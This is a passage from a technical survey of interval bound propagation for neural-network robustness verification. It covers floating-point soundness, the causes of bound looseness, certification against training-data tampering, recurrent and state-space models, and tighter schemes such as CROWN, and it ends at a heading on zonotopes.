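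The remedy is outward rounding, the directed rounding that Sunaga used. In centre and radius form, neither rounding up nor rounding down is safe for the centre, so the program has to add a bound on the centre's rounding error to the radius and then round the radius up. This makes the intervals slightly wider. Szász and colleagues prove that for a sum of known numbers, intervals computed this way contain the exact result, whatever order the program adds the terms in.

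That protects the bounds on the ideal network, but the deployed network rounds too. *TAO* (2025), which describes a protocol for checking neural network computations within set tolerances, lists several reasons the same network can give different results on different runs or machines. Parallel hardware may add the terms of a sum in a different order, and software may fuse several operations into one. Some systems force every run to use the same order, but this makes them considerably slower and takes considerable engineering effort.

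Besides the networks sensitive to precision, Szász and colleagues built three networks whose hidden behaviour depended on the order of additions. Every verifier they tested detected this behaviour in the easiest network, some detected it in the second, and none detected it in the hardest. Methods with tighter bounds than IBP had no advantage in principle, because for a plain sum of constants they give the same bounds as interval arithmetic or slightly wider ones.

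A verifier could in principle look for the order of additions that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the terms by size does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect the general problem is NP-hard. They expect a practical solution to need strong assumptions about the deployment. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would model the ideal network more accurately without improving the model of the deployed one.

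Rounding can also break the endpoint rule for activation functions. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. The smallest output can then come from an input inside the interval, and evaluating only the endpoints would miss it.

Bounding each operation inside the function separately, with outward rounding, would cover such cases if the network uses the same operations. But x appears twice in SoftSign's formula, so the dependency problem makes the bounds wider than necessary. On [1, 3], for instance, the numerator lies in [1, 3] and the denominator in [2, 4], so the quotient is bounded by [0.25, 1.5], although SoftSign only ranges from 0.5 to 0.75.

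The same paper examines tools that verify the network's program code, including its floating-point operations. This code is the right thing to verify, but the tools do not scale well to large networks.

### A machine-checked proof of soundness

As part of TorchLean, George and colleagues prove in the proof checker Lean that IBP is sound. They represent a network as a graph in which each node is one operation and comes after the nodes that supply its inputs. This representation covers branches and residual connections as well as simple chains.

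The first theorem concerns a list of boxes that someone else may have computed. If the inputs lie in their boxes, and each later box follows from the boxes before it by the rule for that operation, then every value in the network lies in its box. The proof goes through the graph one node at a time, as in the argument for a simple chain. A second theorem shows that TorchLean's own IBP procedure meets these conditions, so when the procedure and TorchLean's evaluator both return a result, the boxes contain the values the evaluator computes.

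Because of the first theorem, a user doesn't have to trust the program that produced the boxes. A small checker can recompute each box from the ones before it and compare the result with the claimed box. It can accept a claimed box that is wider than the recomputed one, since the wider box is still sound, but it has to reject a narrower one.

Both theorems cover only selected operations, and they apply to the arithmetic defined inside Lean, not to the hardware. For 32-bit numbers, George and colleagues wrote a bit-by-bit model of the arithmetic and proved, operation by operation, that its outward-rounded intervals contain the exact results. They explicitly assume that the processor or graphics card behaves like the model. Functions such as tanh and exp are harder to bound because the floating-point standard largely leaves their results to software libraries. TorchLean can get rigorous bounds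 on them by calling an external library, but Lean doesn't verify that library.

The IBP procedure was also tried on 30 robustness questions about MNIST networks, using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic for speed, and proved robustness in none of them.

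## Why do the bounds loosen from layer to layer?

IBP finds the smallest output box for a single affine or ReLU layer. For a whole network, its bounds are usually too wide, and the excess tends to grow with depth. A box does not record that several neurons depend on the same inputs, so the next layer's bounds allow for combinations of values that no input produces.

### A failed proof without unstable neurons

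At ε = 0.4, both hidden neurons of the small network have centre 1 and radius 0.8. Their intervals are [0.2, 1.8], so both neurons are active and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The margin is z₁ + z₂ − 0.5. IBP adds the two radii and gets centre 1.5 and radius 1.6, which is the interval [−0.1, 3.1]. The lower limit is negative, so the verdict is "unknown".

In terms of the inputs, z₁ + z₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, so the margin is 2x₁ − 0.5 and does not depend on x₂. Since x₁ lies in [0.6, 1.4], the true range of the margin is [0.7, 2.3], and the network is robust in this box. IBP's lower limit of −0.1 would again require x₂ to be −0.4 in z₁ and 0.4 in z₂ at the same time. The true radius is 0.8 and IBP's is 1.6, so the tightness ratio is 0.5.

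*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) has a similar example, a tiny network that steers a drone away from an intruder. Its inputs are the distance x, in [4, 6], and the angle of approach y, in [1, 5]. The hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, both always positive, and the steering angle is their difference, x + 2y. The angle ranges over [6, 16], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 22], so it cannot prove that the angle stays below 20. An output of 22 would need x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the second, which is impossible because both neurons receive the same inputs.

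### Two radii for the same layers

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, study this loss in linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices without activation functions. Take two layers, W₁ and then W₂, and let ε stand for the vector of input radii. The two matrices multiply out to a single matrix W₂W₁, and for a single affine layer the absolute-weight rule is exact. The two radii are therefore

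smallest output box: |W₂W₁|ε

IBP: |W₂||W₁|ε.

Both boxes have the same centre, so all the looseness is in the radius. The first radius formula multiplies the matrices and then takes absolute values, while IBP takes absolute values at each layer and then multiplies.

An input reaches an output along one path through each hidden neuron, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. The input's effect on the output is the sum of these products. The smallest output box depends on the absolute value of that sum, in which products of opposite sign cancel. IBP adds the absolute values of the products, so they can't cancel. For the margin of the small network, W₂ is the row (1, 1), and the paths are as follows.

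| Input | Path products | Absolute value of their sum | Sum of their absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 1 and −1 | 0 | 2 |

Multiplying by 0.4 and adding the rows gives 0.8 for the smallest output box and 1.6 for IBP. If every path product cancels, as in x − x, the ratio of the smallest box to the IBP box is zero.

For L layers, the radii are |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε and |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε, and each path passes through one neuron in every hidden layer. Mao and colleagues prove this by treating all the earlier layers as one, and have since formalised the proofs in Lean.

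Merging the last layer with the margin avoids part of the loosening, because it multiplies the two matrices before taking absolute values. A program could merge earlier layers too, but only where no neuron in between is unstable.

Loose bounds also matter when a network replaces a computationally intensive calculation inside an optimisation problem. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that propagating loose bounds through the layers gives the problem a much weaker continuous relaxation, the simplified version that a solver uses to limit its search.

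### When IBP is exact

For two linear layers, IBP is exact on every input box if and only if no path products cancel. Mao and colleagues state this condition for each pair of one input and one output, whose path products must be either all at least zero or all at most zero. They call networks that meet it propagation invariant. The margin of the small network meets this condition for x₁ but not for x₂.

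IBP is exact if all weights are non-negative, because then no product of weights along a path can be negative. This remains true with ReLU, even if some neurons are unstable. Raising an input never lowers any neuron, so every neuron reaches its lower limit at the lowest corner of the input box and its upper limit at the highest corner. IBP then amounts to running the network on these two corners.

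The signs of path products also show whether an output can fall when an input rises. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) calls this test sign verification and uses a MIP solver for networks that do not pass it. The test has to check each path separately, because each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of path products and can be nonnegative even when one of them is negative. In the small network, W₂W₁ is (2, 0), which has no negative entry. Yet at x₁ = 0 the margin is |x₂| − 0.5, which falls and then rises as x₂ increases.

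Non-negative weights greatly restrict what a network can compute. Mao and colleagues show that they are not necessary for exactness, but their condition is still strict. Suppose that W₂W₁ is a d × d matrix and that no weight is zero. Under this condition, all paths from input j to output i have the same sign, so the sign of entry (i, j) is the sign of any one hidden neuron's weight from input j times the sign of that neuron's weight to output i.

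One sign per input and one sign per output therefore determine all d² signs of the product. Flipping all 2d of them leaves the product's signs unchanged, so only 2d − 1 are free. For d = 10, 19 free signs determine all 100 signs of the product.

The sign of an entry shows whether an output rises or falls when an input rises. Under the exactness condition, any two outputs must move in the same direction for every input or in opposite directions for every input. In a linear digit classifier that met this condition, the ten classes would form at most two groups, and brightening a pixel would raise every score in one group and lower every score in the other.

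Equivalently, every two-by-two block of the product must contain an even number of negative entries. The matrix W₁ of the small network has one negative entry, so no pair of layers without zero weights can have W₁ as its product and be exact under IBP. Zeros relax the condition. For example, the identity matrix followed by W₁ is exact. The condition is stricter with more than two layers because more path products have to agree. Mao and colleagues see these restrictions as one reason networks lose accuracy when training pushes them towards tight box bounds.

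### The ratio in a random network

Before training, the weights are random, so the products of weights along different paths often differ in sign. For two linear layers with n hidden neurons and independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero, IBP adds n absolute values for each pair of input and output, so its radius grows in proportion to n. The positive and negative products in the true sum mostly cancel, so its typical size grows only in proportion to √n. The tightness ratio therefore falls as 1/√n.

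Mao and colleagues calculate it exactly. If the weights have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, their average absolute values are √(2/π)σ₁ and √(2/π)σ₂. The expected sum of the n absolute products is then (2/π)nσ₁σ₂. Dividing the expected absolute value of the true sum by this gives

ratio = √π Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The standard deviations cancel, so starting with smaller weights does not help.

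The ratio is 1 for one hidden neuron, 0.79 for two, about 0.125 for 100 and about 0.056 for 500. The last figure is close to the value for the final hidden layer of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network common in papers on certified training. The formula compares average radii over random weights, so the bounds for an individual network can be tighter or looser. For example, the margin of the small network, which has two hidden neurons, has a ratio of 0.5 rather than 0.79.

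Depth reduces the ratio much faster than width does. For L layers, the ratio is at most the two-layer ratio for the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). With six layers and a narrowest width of 500, the ratio is at most 0.056³, which is less than 0.0002. The proof groups the layers in pairs and counts only the cancellation within each pair, so the real ratio can be lower.

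*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* considers networks of random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. With n neurons per layer, each matrix multiplies IBP's radius by about √(2n/π). A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the radius of the smallest output box is about √(2n/π) times the input radius, however many layers there are. For n = 100 this factor is about 8, so after five layers the smallest output box is about 8 times as wide as the input box, while IBP's is about 32,000 times as wide.

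ReLU improves the ratio a little in a random network. For a given input, about half of the neurons output zero, and they stay at zero throughout a small enough box around that input. Paths through these neurons add nothing to either radius, so about n/2 paths remain. The ratio falls as one over the square root of the number of paths, so halving the paths raises it by a factor that approaches √2 in wide networks. At width 500, the ratio is about 0.079 instead of 0.056. In simulations on MNIST, Mao and colleagues found this factor to be 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with √2 ≈ 1.414. For untrained versions of CNN7, they also found the predicted decline in the ratio with width and the exponential decline with depth.

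### A local ratio for ReLU networks

In a trained ReLU network, finding the smallest output box requires an exact verifier, which is too slow for most networks. Mao and colleagues therefore measure the ratio in a very small box around one input. If no neuron's input is exactly zero at that input, a small enough box has no unstable neurons. The network is then affine inside the box, with the original matrices except that the rows of dead neurons are set to zero, so the two formulas for linear networks apply. The resulting local ratio compares how fast the two radii grow as ε increases from zero.

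Xie and Alanwar give a version of this ratio for the margin that also covers other operations, using local slopes in place of weights. Its reciprocal is the sum of the absolute path products divided by the ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient. At (1, 0) in the small network, the absolute path products sum to 4 and the gradient is (2, 0). The reciprocal is 4/2 = 2, so IBP subtracts twice as much from the margin as necessary, and the ratio is again 0.5.

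The local ratio is only an approximation in larger boxes, where some neurons become unstable. In the small network it is exact up to ε = 0.5, where the lower limits of both hidden neurons reach zero. At ε = 0.6 the true range of the margin is [0.3, 2.7] and IBP gives [−0.5, 3.9], so the ratio of the radii is 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. This is higher than the local ratio because ReLU cuts off the part of IBP's intervals below zero but doesn't change the true range of the margin.

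Mao and colleagues compared the local ratio with the true ratio, which they computed with a MIP solver for small three-layer convolutional networks. For MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.05, the average relative error was at most about 0.5% for perturbations up to that size and 2.2% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it stayed below 0.3% for a network trained on PGD attacks. For a network trained with IBP, the local ratio was about 1.2% too high.

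The approximation works well when few neurons are unstable. Mao and colleagues put the share of unstable neurons at about 1% for the networks and perturbation sizes usual in this field, citing *Certified Training* (2022). That paper also describes an adversarially trained network with many unstable neurons, especially in its later layers. The local ratio may be less accurate for such networks, particularly if they are too large for a MIP solver to check.

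### How fast the intervals widen

The tightness ratio compares two radii and does not depend on their overall scale. If all the weights in a linear network double, both radii grow by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. The absolute width of the bounds is a separate quantity, although Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) also call it tightness in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. They study width because extremely wide bounds at the start of training make certified training unstable, so ε has to be raised slowly from zero over a long phase.

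In an affine layer, the absolute-weight rule makes the width of each neuron's interval a sum of n terms, each an incoming width times the absolute value of its weight. The layer's weights are independent of the incoming widths, so the layer multiplies the expected width by n E|W|, where E|W| is the average absolute weight.

ReLU then halves the expected width. If a weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the biases start at zero, an interval is as likely as its mirror image on the other side of zero. For example, ReLU keeps a length of 2.2 from [−0.2, 2.2] and a length of 0.2 from its mirror image, [−2.2, 0.2]. Together these make 2.4, the full width of one interval, so on average ReLU keeps half. An affine layer with ReLU therefore has

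expected growth = (n/2) E|W|.

A common way to initialise a network is to draw each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. The average absolute weight is then 1/(2√n), and the growth is √n/4. Shi and colleagues call this Xavier initialisation and compare it with other initialisations by averaging 100 random trials.

| Initialisation | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
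| Xavier (uniform) | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming (uniform) | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
| IBP initialisation | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The values of n come from a seven-layer convolutional network. Each neuron has 27 inputs for a 3 × 3 kernel on a colour image, and 32,768 in the first fully connected layer. Multiplying the Xavier figures for the network's six hidden layers gives intervals about 150,000 times as wide as the input intervals. The orthogonal figures are half of √(2n/π), because √(2n/π) is the growth without activation functions and ReLU halves it.

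Kaiming initialisation has the fastest growth in the table, although it is designed to keep the network's ordinary values at a steady size from layer to layer. Weights of size about 1/√n keep those values steady because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Interval widths add up without cancelling, so keeping them steady requires weights of size about 1/n.

In their IBP initialisation, Shi and colleagues therefore draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is √(2/π) times this, or 2/n, so the growth is (n/2)(2/n) = 1. A residual connection would double the growth because it adds the widths of its two branches, so they halve the weights that follow it.

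This initialisation keeps IBP's intervals at a constant width but does not make them more accurate. Each layer multiplies the variance of the ordinary values by n/2 times the variance of the weights, and this product is π/n here. At n = 576, each layer therefore reduces their standard deviation to about 7% of its previous value, while the intervals stay the same width. The factor for the standard deviation, √(π/n), is also the tightness ratio of a wide two-layer ReLU network before training.

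Mao and colleagues found the same difference between width and accuracy when they initialised networks this way. As they added layers, the loss computed from IBP bounds improved slightly, while the tightness ratio fell exponentially.

Batch normalisation partly undoes the effect of Shi and colleagues' initialisation on width, because it widens the intervals again when the spread of a neuron's values is below one. They acknowledge this limitation. In a seven-layer network with batch normalisation after every layer, they measured the logarithm of the total growth in width during the first epoch (pass through the training data) as 16.29 with ordinary initialisation and 11.56 with theirs. A value of zero would mean no overall growth.

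Once training begins, ReLU no longer halves the average width, because more neurons have negative centres than positive ones. *Certified Training* shows that the average radius after ReLU then grows more than proportionally with the radius before it. Suppose that three quarters of the centres are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the rest between 0 and 1. Increasing the input radius tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, then increases the average output radius about 14-fold, from about 0.026 to 0.375. Doubling ε can therefore more than double the width of the final bounds.

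The same paper reports average row sums of |W| for trained CIFAR-10 networks, with batch normalisation merged into the weights. In a network trained on PGD attacks, the averages rise from 4.56 in the first layer to 40.07 in the last, and the product of all seven is about 350 million before any reduction by ReLU. In a network trained with IBP, the average is only 0.64 in the first layer but 97.20 in the last. The IBP-trained network's last layer therefore widens the intervals more than twice as much as the PGD-trained network's, even though IBP training generally produces much higher tightness ratios.

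## What happens when the weights are uncertain or a layer is repeated?

The absolute-weight rule assumes fixed weights. That assumption fails if, for example, an attacker may have altered some of the training data, because the weights then depend on the attacker's changes. IBP can still bound such a network by giving every weight its own interval, but the rule is then no longer exact for a single layer.

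### Multiplying two intervals

Take one weight w = a + e and one input x = c + d, where e can be any number from −R to R and d any number from −r to r. Their product is

wx = ac + ad + ec + ed.

The term ac is constant and becomes the new centre. The term ad has size at most |a|r, and it is the only varying term when the weight is fixed. The term ec has size at most R|c| and comes from the uncertainty in the weight alone. The term ed has size at most Rr and comes from the two deviations together. Adding these limits over all inputs to each neuron gives the rule for a layer whose weights have centres A and radii R:

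new centre = Ac

new radius = |A|r + R|c| + Rr

A known bias shifts the centre as before, and an uncertain bias also adds its own radius.

Suppose every entry of W₁ in the small network is uncertain by 0.1 and ε = 0.2. For both hidden neurons, |A|r is 0.4, R|c| is 0.1 × (1 + 0) = 0.1, and Rr is 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.04, so the radius grows from 0.4 to 0.54. If the second layer's weights are exact, the lower limit of the margin falls from 0.7 to 0.42, and IBP still certifies the input.

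The rule gives each hidden neuron a lower limit of 0.46, but the true limit is 0.50. The error comes from the term ed. If neither interval goes below zero, the product is largest when both factors are at their upper limits, where ad, ec and ed are all positive. The product is smallest when both factors are at their lower limits, where ad and ec are negative but ed, the product of two negative deviations, equals +Rr. The rule subtracts Rr instead of adding it, so its lower limit is too low by 2Rr.

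The error is largest for products such as [0, 2] × [0, 2]. Both intervals have centre 1 and radius 1, so the rule gives centre 1 and radius 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, or the interval [−2, 4]. This is 1.5 times as wide as the exact product, [0, 4], which has radius 2.

Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, proves that the centre-radius product of two intervals is at worst 1.5 times as wide as their exact product. The same limit holds for every entry of a matrix product, because an entry is a sum of products and adding intervals causes no further overestimation. The factor is much smaller for narrow intervals. If one radius is at most a fraction e of its centre's absolute value and the other at most a fraction f, the factor is at most 1 + ef/(e + f). For two intervals with radii of 10%, this is 1.05. If one interval has a radius of 10% and the other contains zero, as the output interval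 of an unstable neuron does, f counts as 1 and the limit is 1.09.

A program could avoid this loss by multiplying endpoints and taking the smallest and largest of the four results, but then it could not use existing fast matrix routines. Rump's rule needs only ordinary matrix products, three to compute Ac, (|A| + R)r and R|c|, and a fourth to bound the rounding error in the centre. *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* (Nguyen, 2010) describes a compromise that uses nine products and has a worst-case factor of 1.18. It splits each interval in one matrix into a part centred on zero and a part that does not cross zero. For [0, 2] × [0, 2] it gives the exact answer.

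In Rump's computations, the factor of 1.5 did not multiply from one operation to the next, and the final radii were about the same as with endpoint arithmetic. That comparison gives little indication of how far the computed intervals are from the true range, because the dependency problem affects endpoint arithmetic too.

### Bounding a whole training run

Interval weights can bound the effect of tampered training data on a network. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a box containing every set of weights that training could reach on any permitted version of the data.

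Ordinary training repeats one step many times. It runs a batch of examples through the network, works backwards to find the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight a little against its gradient. Abstract Gradient Training carries out the same steps with intervals:

1. Start from the known initial weights, with radius zero.
2. Bound each example's outputs with interval matrix products.
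3. Bound its gradients by multiplying backwards through the transposed weight matrices. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for an active neuron, 0 for a dead one and anywhere in [0, 1] for an unstable one.
4. Combine the gradient intervals over the batch, allowing for up to n tampered examples.
5. Subtract the learning rate times the combined gradient interval from the weight interval.

Step 4 depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can remove up to n examples from a batch of b, the upper limit on a weight's average gradient is the mean of the b − n largest per-example upper limits. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, just one could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training must clip every gradient entry to a fixed range. In both cases the method picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker would have to choose one set for all the weights.

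Step 5 can never make a weight's interval narrower, because the new width is the old width plus the learning rate times the width of the gradient interval. Real gradient descent can bring two nearby sets of weights closer together, for instance on a bowl-shaped loss with small steps. The interval update cannot reproduce this because it treats the weight and its gradient as independent, which is the dependency problem again.

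To certify a prediction, the method runs the test input through the network with the final weight intervals. If the predicted class's lowest score exceeds every other class's highest score, no permitted tampering could have changed the prediction. The guarantee assumes that every version of the training run uses the same initial weights, order of examples and settings.

Sosnin and colleagues use such certificates in three ways. For data poisoning, they bound how many test predictions an attacker can corrupt. For machine unlearning, where people ask for their data to be removed, they identify predictions that would stay the same if the model were retrained without up to n examples, so an operator could keep serving those predictions until then. In differential privacy, which hides each person's contribution by adding noise, a prediction that stays the same under many substitutions needs less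 noise. With noise set this way, accuracy stayed close to the noise-free level at privacy budgets up to ten times smaller than the standard method needs.

### How wide the weight intervals become

One experiment is small enough that the intervals can be compared with the exact answer. A classifier with ten parameters was trained for 14 steps to separate 128 points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The attacker could flip one training label. The table gives the total width of the ten final parameter intervals.

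| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Optimisation solver, one training step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Optimisation solver, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

Retraining with each possible flip confirmed that each limit found by the last method is reached by at least one flip. IBP's intervals are therefore about 22 times too wide in total. More than half of the excess remains when the solver handles each step exactly but puts the weights back in a box before the next step, so most of the excess comes from this repeated boxing.

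The intervals are more useful when each batch is large, because the tampered examples then make up a small share of it. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network for retinal scans to recognise a disease that its earlier training had left out. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. The attacker needed to mislabel about 600 scans per batch before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network.

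The label-flipping experiment on MNIST used a linear classifier trained on images compressed to 32 features each. Computing the bounds took a few seconds. A competing defence that trains 3,000 models took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees in every comparison.

More layers, more neurons, a higher learning rate, longer training and smaller batches all widen the intervals. Multi-class problems are also difficult, because the interval bounds on the gradient of the usual loss are loose. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use the same weight boxes to bound the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. They warn that the boxes can become too wide to give a useful bound as depth or training time increases. In their largest experiments, they train only a small classifier on top of a fixed language model.

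### The wrapping effect

A recurrent network also reuses a layer, reading a sequence one item at a time and updating a vector called the state with the same layer at every step. IBP has to fit a new upright box around the state's possible values each time, even if the layer has rotated the old box. Any extra space in the new box becomes part of the next step's input, so the excess compounds.

Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with a state of two numbers, updated by

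hₜ = Uhₜ₋₁ + bxₜ, with U = 0.6[[1, 1], [−1, 1]] and b = (½, ½).

The state starts at zero, and each input xₜ lies in [−ε, ε]. Multiplying by U rotates the state by 45 degrees and scales its length by 0.6√2, or about 0.85. The effect of each input therefore fades, and the state's length never exceeds about 4.67ε.

The matrix |U| has 0.6 in every position, so it multiplies a radius of (1, 1) by 1.2. Each new input adds ε/2 to both radii. IBP's radius therefore follows rₜ = 1.2rₜ₋₁ + ε/2, which gives

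rₜ = 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

An input that arrived k steps ago has since passed through Uᵏ. The smallest box uses the absolute values of the entries of Uᵏb, after terms of opposite sign have cancelled. IBP uses |U|ᵏ|b| instead, just as it uses |W₂||W₁| instead of |W₂W₁| for two ordinary layers. The table compares the radii for the first coordinate, in multiples of ε.

| Step | Smallest box | IBP |
|---|---|---|
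| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 2.51 | 12.98 |
| 50 | 3.03 | about 22,700 |

A smaller ε only delays the growth. Replacing the box with a disk stops it, because rotating a disk does not change its shape. The disk's radius follows ρₜ = 0.85ρₜ₋₁ + ε/√2 and stays below 4.67ε.

### Layers that only fade

Many recent sequence models use no rotation. Mamba, a state-space model that some language models use in place of attention, updates each number in its state separately by the rule h ← ah + u. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast old information fades, while u adds new information. Both depend on the input but not on h. The transition matrix is therefore diagonal, with no negative entries.

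Given intervals for a and u, Xie and Alanwar prove that IBP with endpoint products finds the exact range of h after any number of steps, so the recurrence adds no looseness. The centre and radius form is a little looser when a is uncertain, because it uses the interval product rule. If a lies in [0.8, 0.9] and u in [0.9, 1.1], the exact range settles at [4.5, 11] over many steps, while the centre and radius form settles at about [2.3, 11].

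This result takes the intervals for a and u as given, but computing them can be very lossy. Xie and Alanwar measured the total looseness on small two-layer models that classify film reviews. The models read up to 4,096 tokens (words) of neutral text before the review, and every token's vector could vary within a tiny box. Looseness here is the reciprocal of the margin's tightness ratio, so a value of 1 means the bound is exact.

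For ten models with fading states, the median looseness changed little between 256 and 4,096 tokens of added text, by a factor of 0.69 to 1.06. It was high, though, ranging from 508 to about 178,000 across models. Certified training reduced it to about 2 or less. No theorem predicts that looseness stays nearly constant as text is added to two-layer models, because errors in the first layer's state can widen the second layer's intervals for a and u.

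Because the box converges, IBP can also bound the limit for an endlessly repeated text without processing every repetition. At a radius of 10⁻⁸, this certified 84% to 93.5% of reviews. However, the guarantee applies only to the limit, not to any finite number of repetitions. A wider bound that covers any number of repetitions, including zero, certified at most 0.5% of reviews.

### Rotating states and gated cells

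Some other state-space models use complex numbers for a. Multiplying by a complex number scales the state by |λ| and rotates it by an angle θ, so boxes on its real and imaginary parts wrap. At each step, the box's width is multiplied by |λ|(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which can exceed 1 even though |λ| is below 1. On two trained models of this kind, the median looseness was about 10⁶⁵ before any neutral text was added. With 1,024 or more added tokens, the bounds for almost every review were too large for 64-bit numbers.

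With the same weights and reviews, the looseness with disks stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length. For any number of steps, the disk's radius is at most π/2 times the distance from its centre to the farthest reachable state. This guarantee requires a fixed rotation, because no single constant bounds the loss if the angle depends on the input.

LSTM and GRU cells, two older recurrent designs, multiply parts of the state by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on both the input and the previous state. The previous state passes through a weight matrix with mixed signs, so boxes can expand while the true states get closer together. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units whose range of true states shrinks in proportion to ε. But its IBP box settles at a width of at least 0.94 for every positive ε, which is large given that an LSTM's outputs only range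 from −1 to 1.

Trained cells behaved similarly. For the median review, small differences between true states shrank along the text, while the intervals in the linearised calculation grew by a factor of 1.17 to 2.3 per token. IBP's certified radius for a single perturbed token fell by a factor of more than 8,000 within 16 tokens of the end of the review, and IBP certified nothing at distances of 128 tokens or more. On Mamba, by contrast, the certified radius was 10 to 18 times as large for a token 1,024 positions back as for the last one, because distant tokens matter less.

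Xie and Alanwar fixed their predictions before the main runs and report that several failed. They expected zonotopes, shapes that record some of the dependence between neurons, to keep a tenth of their initial certified radius out to 1,024 tokens on 80% of reviews. This happened on none of the reviews for the GRU and on 14% to 58.5% for the LSTM.

### Slow channels and training

The first attempt at certified training for unlimited contexts also failed. The Mamba models, and similar models built on minGRU, a simplified GRU, could no longer be certified when the text repeated endlessly.

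The cause was mostly slow channels, the parts of the state that take more tokens to forget than a training document contains. These models scale new information by about 1 − a, where a is the fraction of the channel's state kept at each step. In the simplified case h ← ah + (1 − a)v, with a fixed and v of radius ρ, h has radius (1 − aᵗ)ρ after t steps from an exactly known start. After 100 tokens, this is almost exactly ρ with a = 0.9, but only about 0.095ρ with a = 0.999. Both radii approach ρ as t grows. Training on short documents can therefore lower the loss by slowing the channel, without making the model more robust over a long context.

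In a second study, where the attacker could replace words with synonyms, Xie and Alanwar added the bound for every number of repetitions to the training loss and limited how slowly a channel could forget. The minGRU-type models reached 83.7% ordinary accuracy, and 72.2% of reviews had certificates for any number of repetitions. Mamba kept nearly all its certificates, but two of its three training runs fell below the required 78% accuracy.

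The minGRU-type models also kept such certificates without the limit on forgetting. With a limit of 512 tokens, text from several thousand tokens back has almost no influence, so certifying endless repetition is close to certifying a single copy. Models trained with this limit retained no detectable evidence of a review after 4,096 neutral tokens. On a separate task that required memory, only a limit of twice the span the task needed preserved both the certificates and most of the memory.

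## How do other bounding schemes recover what a box loses?

IBP cannot prove that the small network is robust at ε = 0.6, because its box allows both hidden neurons to be zero at once, which no permitted input can produce. Tighter schemes avoid this by keeping some record of how the neurons depend on the inputs. In the example, they all start from the same exact bounds on each hidden neuron's input, l = −0.2 and u = 2.2.

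| Scheme | What it keeps besides intervals | Margin at ε = 0.6 | Certifies for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | nothing | [−0.50, 3.90] | 0.375 |
| Zonotope | error terms that neurons share | [0.23, 2.80] | 0.707 |
| CROWN, lower slope 1 | linear bounds in terms of the inputs | [0.30, 2.80] | 0.75 |
| Triangle linear programme | all linear constraints at once | [0.30, 2.80] | 0.75 |
| Exact | the ReLU function itself | [0.30, 2.70] | 0.75 |

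Every scheme except IBP proves robustness at ε = 0.6. The network is robust for any ε below 0.75, so on this input CROWN and the linear programme give the same verdicts as an exact verifier.

### Straight lines around a ReLU

Only unstable neurons need any approximation. The linear schemes enclose the bend in h = max(0, z) between straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

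h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

h ≥ αz.

The ReLU output h = max(0, z) is at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Slope 0 gives h ≥ 0, and slope 1 gives h ≥ z. For both hidden neurons of the small network, the upper line is h ≤ (11/12)(z + 0.2).

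On a graph of h against z, the upper line and the lower lines of slope 0 and 1 enclose a triangle of area 0.22 for these neurons. IBP allows any h in [0, 2.2] with any z in [−0.2, 2.2], a rectangle of area 5.28. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the triangle is the best convex relaxation of a single ReLU for given l and u, so no further linear constraint on that neuron's input and output can shrink it.

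Curved activation functions need different bounding lines. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) bound tanh and the sigmoid with tangents and the line through the curve's two endpoints. If the interval includes zero, where these functions change from curving upwards to curving downwards, each bounding line passes through one endpoint and is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero. A binary search finds the point of contact.

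### Zonotopes

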